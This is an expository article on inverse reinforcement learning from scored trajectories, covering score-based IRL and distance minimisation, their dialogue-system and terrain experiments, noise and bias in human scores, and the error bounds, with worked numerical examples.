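# Learning Reward Functions from Scored Trajectories and Sparse, Noisy Human Feedback

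## Learning a reward from scores instead of demonstrations

Learning from scored trajectories is a branch of machine learning in which a person watches an agent (a robot, or a program that acts step by step) attempt a task and grades the whole attempt with one number. An algorithm then infers from such grades how good each moment was. The approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can perform. For example, someone using a joystick to make a robot arm hang a cup on a hook may well drop the cup. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares three ways of guiding a robot through a task, suggests that joysticks are less efficient when the user must coordinate several translations and rotations at once. The same person can watch the arm try on its own, see that it reached the hook but banged the table on the way, and give the attempt 6 out of 10.

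Many machines are easier to judge than to operate. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed to robots with more actuators than a simple interface can control, and to simulated helicopters, which take an expert to fly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the same point about robots whose bodies are very different from a human's. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, compared the scorer to an Olympic judge or a food critic, who must score reliably but need not be good at the sport or at cooking.

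### What inverse reinforcement learning needs from an expert

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state and takes an action. For the arm, the state might be the positions of its joints and the cup. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given only the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

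One attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and usually actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by learning from the rewards received.

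Writing a reward function by hand is awkward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of cars merging onto a motorway. A designer might award +1 for every action that brings two cars' speeds closer together near the junction. This reward ignores distance, so it doesn't discourage a car from cutting in just ahead of another. The designer has to balance each additional term against the others by trial and error.

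Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids writing the reward function by hand by looking for one that would explain an expert's demonstrations. In classical IRL, the expert must perform the task close to optimally, because the algorithm treats each choice as evidence of what the expert wants. If the expert handles a joystick clumsily, the learned reward would favor clumsy movements. Many IRL algorithms also need the expert's transition function, which is hard to estimate for a human. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) describes further practical problems. The algorithms need many demonstrations, and some must solve a full reinforcement learning problem many times. Others also need random trajectories, but people find it hard to act randomly or badly on request.

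Some later methods cope better with imperfect demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the maximum-entropy approach, which models the expert as noisy. The probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, so poor trajectories are unlikely but possible. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, object that such methods tolerate only limited imperfection in the demonstrations and that their results still depend heavily on demonstration quality.

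Demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, even when the expert is perfect. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Scores rule out many of these rewards. The zero reward, for example, predicts a score of zero for every attempt, so a few honest scores of six or seven rule it out.

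Scoring also lets people judge attempts they didn't perform. The attempts can come from the agent itself, several mediocre operators or old logs, and the algorithm doesn't need a model of how the performer's actions changed the world. However, Burchfiel and colleagues assume that the scorer is near-optimal, whereas IRL makes that assumption about the demonstrator.

The usual argument for learning a reward function, rather than training the agent to copy the best-scoring attempts, is that the reward can transfer to a different robot. A policy that suits one arm may be useless on an arm with a looser joint, because the same actions now have different results. A reward for keeping the cup upright still applies to both arms, and a planner can use it to find new actions for the second.

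### From one score to a reward for every step

Most of these methods assume that the judge has a reward function in mind, even if the judge can't write it down, and that the score approximates the return under that function. El Asri and colleagues express this as an equation: the score equals the discounted sum of the judge's rewards plus noise that averages to zero.

A further assumption makes the problem tractable. Let φ(s) be a list of d measurable features of a state, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled demonstrators the same way. With v for the score and η for the noise, three lines then connect the score to the weights:

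v = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + η

v = w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … + η

v = w·[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] + η = w·ψ(τ) + η

The first line states the assumption about scores, the second substitutes the linear reward, and the third factors out w. The bracketed term is the feature sum ψ(τ), which a program can compute from the recorded trajectory without information about the judge. The same weights turn a feature sum into a score and a single state's features into a reward, so estimating them from scores, usually by least squares, also gives the per-step reward function.

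As an invented example, suppose two features matter for the arm with the cup. φ₁ is 1 at every step in which the cup is upright, and φ₂ is 1 at every step in which the arm touches the table. In attempt A, the cup is upright for 8 steps and the arm touches the table for 1, and the judge gives 6. In attempt B, the counts are 9 and 3, and the judge gives 3. Without discounting, this gives the equations 8w₁ + w₂ = 6 and 9w₁ + 3w₂ = 3, whose only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. The two scores therefore imply a penalty of two points for each step in which the arm touches the table, even though the judge never rated touching the table separately.

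The return of a long attempt can exceed a fixed grading scale, because it is a sum over steps. In the example, an attempt that keeps the cup upright for 20 steps and never touches the table would have a return of 20, on a scale that stops at 10. El Asri and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated tests by drawing rewards between 0 and 1 and setting γ to 0.9, which caps any return at 10. But at γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps into the attempt counts for about half a percent of one at the start, and a person watching a robot hang up a cup probably cares a great deal about how it ends. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards over short clips with no discount, and noted that this assumes the judge doesn't care when things happen within the clip. For attempts that last hundreds of steps, the choice of γ is a substantive assumption about how the judge weighs early and late events, and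 there is usually little to check it against.

Burchfiel and colleagues defend the assumption as the natural counterpart of one that IRL already makes, since an expert who is not maximising a discounted sum of rewards will mislead IRL too. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that people grade an attempt by adding up its moments, only that scores are no worse than demonstrations on this point. A judge who gives zero to any attempt with a collision, whatever else happened, does not fit the formula unless the features happen to accommodate that rule.

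### Why the score cannot go on the last step

A simpler scheme would skip the inference and give the agent its score as a reward on the final state. El Asri and colleagues warn against this because trajectories of very different lengths can end in the same state with similar scores. Suppose the arm hangs the cup on the hook in 20 steps on one attempt and 60 on another, and the judge gives both a 7. At γ = 0.95, a final reward of 7 has a discounted value of about 2.5 at the start of the short attempt and about 0.3 at the start of the long one, although the judge rated them equally. If a third attempt breaks a glass on the way, hangs the cup on the same hook and gets a 2, the same final state would need a reward of both 7 and 2. A reward on the final state cannot reflect how the arm got there unless the state records what happened earlier.

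Using human scores directly as the reward would also take too much human time. A person would have to judge every attempt, and Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A fitted reward function can evaluate new attempts without a person watching.

### Few scores, and scores that are wrong

In this literature, "sparse feedback" can mean that few trajectories have scores, because people's patience is limited, or that one score covers many steps. Liu and colleagues worked with both kinds at once. In a simulated task where a robot arm presses a button, their human scorers gave one score from 0 to 10 per 300-step episode, and about three hundred scores were enough to train a good policy.

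Three hundred scores of 300-step trajectories cover 90,000 steps, and 300 numbers are not enough to recover 90,000 unrelated rewards. The linear form reduces the unknowns to the d weights, however long the trajectories are. The trajectories must still vary, because a unique solution requires at least d of them with linearly independent feature sums, as Burchfiel and colleagues note. If every attempt by the arm had the same ratio of upright steps to table contacts, even a thousand scores would not separate the two weights. When there are too few scored trajectories, it helps to score more, choose better ones to score, or add assumptions about w, but not to record the same behaviour for longer.

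Scoring noise, the gap between the score given and the return under the judge's own reward function, comes in three forms.

- Random error is plain inconsistency: the same attempt gets a 6 before lunch and a 7 after it. More scores average it out.
- Systematic bias pushes scores in a consistent direction, and more scores from the same judge do nothing to remove it.
- Quantisation is the rounding that a coarse scale forces on the judge. The error is at most half the width of a step, so half a point on a whole-number scale, and a full point if the judge has only five evenly spaced grades for a range of ten.

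Random error does the most harm when there are few scores. If the judge in the earlier example had given attempt B a 4 instead of a 3, the solution would be w₁ ≈ 0.93 and w₂ ≈ −1.47, and the penalty for touching the table would shrink by more than a quarter. An algorithm couldn't detect the error from these two scores, because two independent equations in two unknowns always have an exact solution. It can detect noise only when it has more scores and no solution fits them all exactly.

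El Asri and colleagues treat rounding as another random error, spread evenly across the half point on either side of the score. This is reasonable when attempts vary enough to use the whole scale. It works less well at the start of training, when every attempt may be poor and get a 1. Rounding then removes the differences in return that the learner needs.

The assumption that noise averages to zero excludes bias, which is harder to handle. A bias that correlates with one of the features looks just like a preference. If a judge gives jerky movement lower scores because it looks bad on video, even though it does no harm, the fitted reward will include a penalty for jerkiness, and no one can tell from the scores alone whether that penalty belongs to the task.

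Judges may also shift their standards during a session. Knox and Stone conjectured that trainers expect more as the agent improves, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behavior. They had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones, and rate each move from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every group saw the same passable route. The mean rating of its first move was 9.8 among people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 among those who had seen it behave well. The workers rated single moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether scores for whole trajectories drift as much. If they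 do, the same trajectory gets different scores early and late in a session, and no fixed w can reproduce them.

### Step-by-step feedback and pairwise preferences

The dog's trainers were giving step-by-step feedback, an older alternative to scoring whole trajectories. In Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't sum approval over future steps, because the trainer is assumed to have already considered the action's long-term effects. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues built in response to their own finding, treats the feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average. Both methods largely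 avoid having to divide one score among many steps, but the trainer has to react while the agent is acting, and people typically lag by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. With whole-trajectory scoring, people can give the score any time after the attempt ends, even a year later from a log.

With pairwise preferences, the judge sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, but not by how much. Christiano et al. used clips of one to two seconds, got an answer every three to five seconds on average, and fitted a reward function under which the preferred clip tends to have the higher total reward. They found that people could compare clips more easily than score them in some domains. El Asri et al. and Liu et al. argue for scores because each scored trajectory can be compared with every other, so a hundred scores imply 4,950 comparisons, while a hundred preferences give only a hundred. However, those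 4,950 comparisons are far from independent, and one careless score can spoil up to 99 of them.

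## Score-based inverse reinforcement learning and a spoken dialogue system

The least-squares fit from scores to rewards comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, programs that talk to people over the telephone to book an appointment or recommend a restaurant. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, wanted a reward function for these systems, but demonstrations were poorly suited to the task. For example, one system had to choose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic tone of voice. No human expert could say for certain which tone was best, but callers could still rate the conversation afterwards.

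Distance minimisation gets its name because it looks for the rewards whose discounted sums are closest to the scores. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin used it to train a dialogue system in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013). In 2016, El Asri and colleagues renamed it score-based inverse reinforcement learning (SBIRL) and proved error bounds for it.

### Fitting the weights

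When there are more scores than weights, usually no w reproduces every score exactly. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared gap between scores and predictions:

L(w) = (v₁ − w·ψ₁)² + (v₂ − w·ψ₂)² + … + (vₙ − w·ψₙ)²

Here ψᵢ is the feature sum of trajectory i. L is shaped like a bowl, and at the bottom its slope in every direction is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives

Σ ψᵢ(vᵢ − w·ψᵢ) = 0

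(Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ) w = Σ vᵢψᵢ

w = (Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ vᵢψᵢ

The matrix Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ is d × d. Its entry in row j and column k is the sum, over all trajectories, of the trajectory's total for feature j times its total for feature k. The program therefore solves d equations in d unknowns, however many trajectories there are.

Suppose a judge's true weights are (2, −1), and three trajectories have the undiscounted feature sums (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Exact scores would be 5, 0 and 4. The matrix entries are 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 and 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, which gives two equations:

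14w₁ + 5w₂ = 23

5w₁ + 5w₂ = 5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 9w₁ = 18, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Different scores would change only the right-hand sides of the equations.

| Scores | Right-hand sides | w₁ | w₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 0, 4 (exact) | 23 and 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 5, 1, 4 (one score too high) | 24 and 7 | 1.89 | −0.49 |
| 6, 1, 5 (every score too high) | 29 and 8 | 2.33 | −0.73 |

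A single one-point error halves the penalty on the second feature, and it is hard to spot. The new weights predict scores of 5.18, 0.91 and 3.78, so the wrong score is only 0.09 from its prediction, while the correct score of 4 is off by 0.22. A designer who discarded the worst-fitting score would discard a correct one. This happens because the second trajectory contains most of the evidence about the second feature, so the fit moves towards whatever score that trajectory gets.

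In the last row, the judge adds a point to every score. The judge still ranks the three attempts correctly and gets the differences between them right. However, the formula predicts a score of zero for a trajectory with no features, so the fit attributes the extra point to the features. Using a hundred copies of each trajectory with the same scores would leave the answer at (2.33, −0.73), because it would multiply both sides of the equations by a hundred. The theory therefore requires noise that averages to zero.

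Statisticians often correct for this kind of bias by fitting an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. In this example, doing so would recover the weights (2, −1) and a constant of 1. But fitting three numbers to three scores leaves no extra score to check for random errors. The SBIRL formula has no intercept, and adding one would not remove a bias that varies with one of the features.

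### Ratings from 740 telephone calls

The formula works only if the matrix has an inverse, and the matrix from the first real data set had none. In 2012, El Asri and colleagues used 740 calls to a system that booked technicians to repair landlines. After each call, the caller filled in a questionnaire that gave an overall rating between −1 and 1. Each possible move from one stage of the dialogue to another had its own feature, equal to 1 when the system made that move and 0 otherwise.

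Every move occurred at least once in the data, but the system always went from its fifth decision point to its third, so a move from 3 to 5 always led to a move from 5 to 3. The division of credit between those two moves could not be determined from any number of calls. The researchers turned to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights and so selects one answer from the many that fit. In 2016 they also mentioned the LASSO, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. Either penalty divides the credit by convention. That does little harm while the two moves always occur together, but the separate rewards would mean little if an engineer redesigned the system to make one move without the other.

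They fitted the rewards on 540 calls and predicted the ratings of the other 200. The predictions differed from the actual ratings by 0.29 on average, on a scale two points wide. They then replaced the ratings with a scripted score computed from task completion, silences, speech recognition failures and the number of turns, and the average difference fell to 0.07. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the reason for the larger error is fairly clear. Some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and rated the call poorly. These calls ended in the same system state as successful ones, so the fitted reward overrated them and underrated the real successes.

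Hang-ups caused similar trouble until the researchers added a separate state for them. Even then, a hang-up can be ambiguous, since someone who calls an airline about prices may hang up satisfied. In *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin treat this as a major obstacle, because task completion affects users' ratings and the system can't compute it during a call. The ratings may be accurate, but the features don't include whether the caller's task was completed. More calls would therefore only give a more precise average rating for different situations that have the same features.

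### Spreading the score over a dialogue

Unlike the 2012 paper, the 2013 paper trained a system with the learned rewards. In training, simulated callers asked for a restaurant by location, price range and type of food. The researchers had trained the caller simulation on 1,234 dialogues between people and machines. A script scored the system, adding 0.25 points for each criterion it got right and taking off 0.75 for each it got wrong, 3 for each it left empty and 0.015 for each turn.

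El Asri and colleagues compared three reward functions fitted to 600 such dialogues. One was distance minimisation. Another put the whole score on the last step, but enlarged it to cancel the discounting, so that length alone didn't reduce a dialogue's value. The agent still received no reward until the end.

The remaining method, reward shaping, estimates the value V(s) of each state from the scores of dialogues that pass through it. It then rewards each move from a state s to the next state s′ by the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s). The intermediate values cancel over a dialogue, and once the method adds back the value of the starting state, only the discounted value of the final state remains. Reward shaping therefore needs a final state that records how the conversation went.

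The policy trained with reward shaping averaged 0.13 on 200 new dialogues, compared with 0.06 for distance minimisation and 0.01 for putting the score on the last step. With 2,300 training dialogues, the averages were 0.13, 0.08 and 0.04. This order fits the claim that spreading a score over the steps speeds up learning, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, extending about 0.1 on either side of each average. The advantage of distance minimisation over putting the score on the last step is well within that uncertainty.

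Distance minimisation ranked dialogues slightly better than reward shaping, with an average rank correlation with the scripted scores of 0.84 against 0.81, but its policy scored lower. That policy finished in fewer than eight turns without confirming any of the three criteria, while the reward-shaping policy took almost twelve turns and confirmed all of them. Because the intervals overlap, this is only weak evidence that a reward function can rank random dialogues well and still be less useful for training an agent that no longer acts at random.

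### From score errors to bad decisions

In 2016, El Asri and colleagues proved a limit on how much a small error in the fit can affect the rewards and, through them, the agent's decisions. They assumed that the true reward is linear in the features and that the trajectories are independent and come from one unchanging source, which excludes trajectories from an agent that is still improving.

Let w be the judge's true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. Even the true weights can't predict noisy scores perfectly. Let ε be the most by which the average squared prediction error of ŵ, over all trajectories from the source, exceeds that of w. Theorem 1 bounds the error in the reward for individual states:

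average of (R(s) − R̂(s))² ≤ (λmax / λmin) · ε

The average on the left is over states drawn from a reference distribution ν. λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ψψᵀ. It measures how much information the trajectories carry about the combination of weights they test least. λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ν. When every state has its own feature, λmax is the probability of the most common state.

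The proof uses the fact that both errors come from the same mistake in the weights, ŵ − w. Because the noise averages to zero, the extra error in predicting scores equals the average of ((ŵ − w)·ψ)². The error in the rewards equals the average of ((ŵ − w)·φ)². If the robot arm's upright steps and table contacts nearly always occur in the same ratio, the scores barely distinguish their weights, so λmin is close to zero and the bound allows a large error in the rewards.

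Theorem 2 concerns the policy. The agent finds the best policy for the fitted reward R̂, and the theorem measures how much value this policy loses under the true reward R:

average squared loss ≤ [2(C₁ + C₂) / (1 − γ)²] · (λmax / λmin) · ε

C₁ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the truly optimal policy visits a state and how often that state occurs under ν. C₂ is the same ratio for the learned policy. Each is at least 1, and is large if its policy often visits states that are rare under ν. El Asri and colleagues concede that these ratios are hard to estimate.

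At γ = 0.9, the term in square brackets is at least 400, the square of 20. The 20 arises because a reward error of the same size at every step adds up to ten times that size over a long trajectory, and this error can count twice, by making the best policy look worse than it is and another look better. Both theorems concern average errors over states, while Burchfiel and colleagues proved a worst-case bound in the same year.

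Corollary 1 adds the number of scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, and apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the fit satisfies

ε ≤ σ² · [d + 2√(d ln(9/δ)) + 2 ln(9/δ)] / n

where σ describes the size of the noise. The main term is proportional to d/n: twice as many features need about twice as many scores. Since ε is a squared error, cutting the typical error in half takes four times as many scores. The bound counts trajectories rather than steps. El Asri and colleagues say that counting steps would be wiser but much more difficult.

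The corollary holds only when n ≥ 6ρ²d ln(9d/δ). The constant ρ limits how extreme any one feature sum can be compared with the average, and it can't be below 1. Take that most favourable value, with 100 features and δ = 0.05. The condition becomes

n ≥ 6 × 100 × ln(18,000) ≈ 5,900

The experiments with 100 features used between 100 and 1,000 trajectories, too few for the corollary's guarantee to apply. The corollary describes how errors should shrink once there is plenty of data, which someone with a few hundred scores doesn't have.

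### Tests on random decision problems

To test the effect of having fewer scores, El Asri and colleagues generated 50 Garnets, which are random MDPs of a chosen size. Each had 100 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state could lead to 10 next states. Every state had its own feature, so the true reward was always linear in the features. A policy that chose actions at random generated trajectories averaging about 100 steps. The scripted judge scored each trajectory by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its return and rounding to a whole number. The researchers meant this to imitate a scale from 0 to 10, although their formula allows scores outside that range.

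They measured how much value the learned policy lost compared with the optimal one. As the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, the loss fell towards zero. With 100 trajectories there is only one score per weight, so ordinary least squares can fit every score exactly, including its noise. The improvement beyond that point suggests that, in problems like these, fewer trajectories can suffice in practice than the 5,900 the corollary's proof requires.

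In another test they held the number of trajectories at 500 and raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5, half the width of the scale. The policies were good when the noise was low, but as it grew they got worse and the results varied more between problems.

The noise in the scores was probably large compared with the differences the judge had to detect, although El Asri and colleagues describe its standard deviation of 1 as 10% of the maximum score. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. If successive rewards are roughly independent, the returns of long random trajectories have a standard deviation of √((1/12) / (1 − 0.81)), or about 0.66. The noise was therefore larger than the usual differences between long trajectories, which makes learning from those scores more impressive than it would seem from the 10% figure. However, the noise was of a kind that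 averages out, and the experiments did not include a judge with a constant bias or one whose standards changed over time.

The same paper compared SBIRL with two IRL algorithms that received the same trajectories without scores, to find how good demonstrations must be before scores are no longer worth the effort of collecting. Projection, from Abbeel and Ng's work on apprenticeship learning, repeatedly adjusts the reward until the agent's average feature sums match the demonstrator's. SCIRL, by Klein and colleagues, treats the demonstrator's choices as a classification problem and obtains a reward from the classifier. The simulated demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest.

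With 300 trajectories, Projection matched SBIRL only when the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of states, and SCIRL needed about 40%. With 500 trajectories, they needed about 80% and 55%, so additional data helped SBIRL more than the other two methods. SBIRL also had a score for each trajectory, which the other methods lacked, so the comparison is mainly useful for deciding whether to pay someone to score trajectories or find a better demonstrator. The results may not carry over directly to a person using a joystick, who is likely to make small errors in every state instead of acting perfectly in some and randomly in others.

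### Booking an appointment

For a more realistic task, El Asri and colleagues returned to booking a repair for a broken landline. *DINASTI* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) describes 1,734 dialogues collected from 385 employees of the telecoms company Orange, who made up to five calls each. The callers pretended that their landline had failed and tried to book an engineer for a free slot on a calendar they had received. The system chose its actions at random, so the data covered every option about equally often in each situation. Calls averaged 10.82 turns, with 4.45 choices by the system. After each call, the caller rated it from 1 to 10.

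In 2016, El Asri and colleagues first fitted an ordinal logistic regression to these ratings, so SBIRL learned from them only indirectly. This kind of model treats ratings as ordered classes, so a 9 is better than an 8, but the step between them need not equal the step from 4 to 5. The model for the appointment system predicted a score from the number of turns, the number of utterances the speech recogniser rejected, the recogniser's average confidence, and task completion. In *Ordinal regression for interaction quality prediction*, El Asri, Khouzaimi and colleagues applied a related technique to dialogues in which experts had rated every exchange from 1 to 5.

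A simulated caller then replaced the employees. The caller and the system each had a random preference between 0 and 1 for each of 30 slots, and the caller accepted only its five favourites. The system could accept a slot, propose another, or ask for confirmation in one of two ways. In this simulation, "task completion" meant the caller's preference for the agreed slot plus half the system's, so it measured how good the slot was, not the share of calls that ended in a booking.

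SBIRL learned rewards from 500, 1,000 or 1,500 random simulated dialogues scored by the ordinal model. An agent then trained on 5,000 dialogues with those rewards, and the researchers tested its policy on 2,000 more. They repeated this procedure 100 times. For comparison, they wrote a simple policy by hand that always repeated back what it had understood. It accepted any slot for which the system's preference was at least 0.5 and, from the fifteenth turn, any slot regardless of preference.

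| Policy | Predicted score | Turns | Recognition rejections | Task completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| SBIRL, 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| SBIRL, 1,000 dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| SBIRL, 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The learned policy used almost two fewer turns per call but lost about a tenth of the task-completion value. Overall, the score predicted by the ordinal model rose by 0.18, and more than half of that gain came from the first 500 dialogues.

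These results show that SBIRL can recover enough of a scoring rule to beat a simple policy under that rule. The same ordinal model supplied the training scores and graded the final policies, and no caller used or rated those policies. The confidence intervals on the predicted scores extend at most 0.008 either way, but they reflect only variation between simulated dialogues, not uncertainty in the ordinal model. The regression had also smoothed out disagreements between the 385 callers before SBIRL received any scores, so the experiment did not test how SBIRL handles inconsistent human ratings.

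The learned policy scores higher because of how it trades turns against slots, and that trade-off is particularly open to doubt. In the original calls, the calendar marked each slot only as free or not, and just one slot suited both the caller and the system. Callers never had to choose between a quick call with a mediocre appointment and a longer call with a better one, so their ratings contain little evidence about how many turns a better slot is worth.

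According to *NASTIA*, a paper on the original system, callers rated its best negotiation strategy 8.28 on average, against 7.40 for earlier systems under the same protocol. That difference is almost five times the simulated gain. Having callers use the learned policy by telephone and rate it the same way would have tested it directly. However, Su warns in a later thesis on dialogue systems that asking users whether a call succeeded can be intrusive and that their answers vary greatly in reliability.

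## Distance minimisation and terrain navigation

In 2016, Burchfiel and colleagues used distance minimisation to find a good route across a landscape photographed from above. They fit the weights with the same regression as El Asri and colleagues, but assume nothing about how the trajectories came about.

Burchfiel and colleagues don't assume that trajectories are drawn independently from one fixed source, so they can't say in advance how many scores are enough. El Asri and colleagues do make that assumption, and their guarantee holds with high probability, where the probability refers to the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from that source. If the source is unknown, no one can calculate that chance. For example, if a demonstrator submitted the same lap of a car park a thousand times, the thousand scores would reveal only the value of that lap. Burchfiel and colleagues therefore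 derived a bound that applies to whatever trajectories were collected, which the designer calculates after the regression.

### A worst-case bound

As before, ψᵢ is the feature sum of trajectory i, vᵢ is its score, w is the judge's true weights and ŵ is the fitted weights. Two numbers describe the errors:

δ = the largest |vᵢ − w·ψᵢ|, the worst scoring error

ε = the largest |vᵢ − ŵ·ψᵢ|, the worst misfit of the regression

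Both are in points of score. (In El Asri and colleagues' theorems, ε was an average squared error.)

Theorem 1 covers any feature sum p that can be built from multiples of the scored ones, p = α₁ψ₁ + … + αₙψₙ. There may be many ways to build p. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, finds the way with the smallest total α = |α₁| + … + |αₙ|. The theorem states that

|w·p − ŵ·p| ≤ α(δ + ε)

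For a single scored trajectory, the true and fitted weights must roughly agree, because both give a return close to the score:

|w·ψᵢ − ŵ·ψᵢ| ≤ |w·ψᵢ − vᵢ| + |vᵢ − ŵ·ψᵢ| ≤ δ + ε

Since p is a sum of multiples of the ψᵢ, its error is the same sum of multiples of their errors:

|w·p − ŵ·p| = |Σ αᵢ(w·ψᵢ − ŵ·ψᵢ)| ≤ Σ |αᵢ|(δ + ε) = α(δ + ε)

Burchfiel and colleagues allow only non-negative multiples, but get the effect of negative ones by adding a copy of each trajectory with its features and score negated. They mistakenly consider the copies unnecessary when all features are positive. For example, no non-negative multiples of (1, 2) and (2, 1) add up to (1, 0).

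Theorem 2 turns this limit on prediction errors into a limit on bad decisions. Let μ(π) be the average feature sum of the trajectories that policy π produces, so that its expected return is w·μ(π). Let π* be the best policy under the true weights and π̂ the best under the fitted ones. Suppose that μ(π*) and μ(π̂) both lie in the convex hull of the scored feature sums, which means that each is a weighted average of them. The weights of an average add up to 1, so α is at most 1 for both policies, and

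w·μ(π*) ≤ ŵ·μ(π*) + (δ + ε), by Theorem 1

ŵ·μ(π*) ≤ ŵ·μ(π̂), because π̂ is the best policy under ŵ

ŵ·μ(π̂) ≤ w·μ(π̂) + (δ + ε), by Theorem 1 again

Chaining the three lines gives w·μ(π*) − w·μ(π̂) ≤ 2(δ + ε). The learned policy loses at most twice the combined error.

For a numerical case, take the three trajectories from the earlier least-squares example, with feature sums (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) and true weights (2, −1). The judge gives scores of 5, 1 and 4. The second is a point too high, so δ = 1. Least squares gives weights of about (1.89, −0.49), and its worst misfit is on the third trajectory, so ε = 0.22. Suppose that a planner can choose between two policies:

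| Policy | Average feature sum | Mix of scored trajectories | True value | Fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2.6, 1.2) | 80% (3, 1) and 20% (1, 2) | 4.0 | 4.32 |
| B | (2.3, 0.3) | 30% (3, 1) and 70% (2, 0) | 4.3 | 4.20 |

The planner picks A and loses 0.3 points. The theorem allows a loss of up to 2 × 1.22 = 2.44, about eight times as much. True values in this hull run from 0 to 5, so the allowed loss is about half the possible range. The bound is loose because the proof allows for every error to be as large as possible and in the worst direction.

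In return, the bound holds for errors that El Asri and colleagues' theory excludes. A judge who adds a point to every score also has δ = 1, and the theorem applies in the same way. But collecting more scores doesn't average the noise away, because δ is a maximum and a new score can only raise it or leave it unchanged. New trajectories tighten the bound mainly when they bring the policies' feature sums inside the hull.

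A designer could choose the weights that minimise the worst misfit instead of the squared error. The true weights fit every score to within δ, so ε could not exceed δ, and the loss inside the hull would be at most 4δ. Burchfiel and colleagues used least squares in their experiments because it is faster to compute and less sensitive to outliers.

The paper describes every part of the bound except the scoring noise as easy to calculate after training. This is true of ε and of the learned policy's α. But calculating α for π* requires knowing π*, which can't be found without the true weights. The designer usually doesn't know δ either, unless rounding is the only source of error, in which case δ is at most half a step of the scale.

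### When the best policy lies outside the data

The convex-hull condition is strict because it requires at least one scored trajectory to have a true return at least as high as the best policy's expected return. If μ(π*) is a weighted average of the scored feature sums, then the expected return of π* is the same weighted average of the scored trajectories' true returns, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. When trajectories start in random places, a lucky start may produce a return that high. But an arm that moves at random will hardly ever hang a cup on a hook, so scored trajectories that are all random are unlikely to meet the condition.

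*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the average feature sums that policies can achieve as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A weighted sum of features reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one optimal policy always lies there. A policy that acts at random averages over many behaviours and usually lies well inside the polytope. Its individual trajectories scatter around that average, and a few dozen of them may not spread far enough to surround the optimal corner.

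Outside the hull, the same three-line proof gives a loss of at most (α* + α̂)(δ + ε), where α* and α̂ are the totals for the two policies. Suppose a policy in the numerical example could reach a feature sum of (5, 0). The combination with the smallest total is 2.5 times (2, 0), so α = 2.5 and the bound on the error rises from 1.22 to 3.06. The actual error also rises, from undervaluing (2, 0) by 0.22 to undervaluing (5, 0) by 0.56, because the error in the first fitted weight is multiplied by five instead of two.

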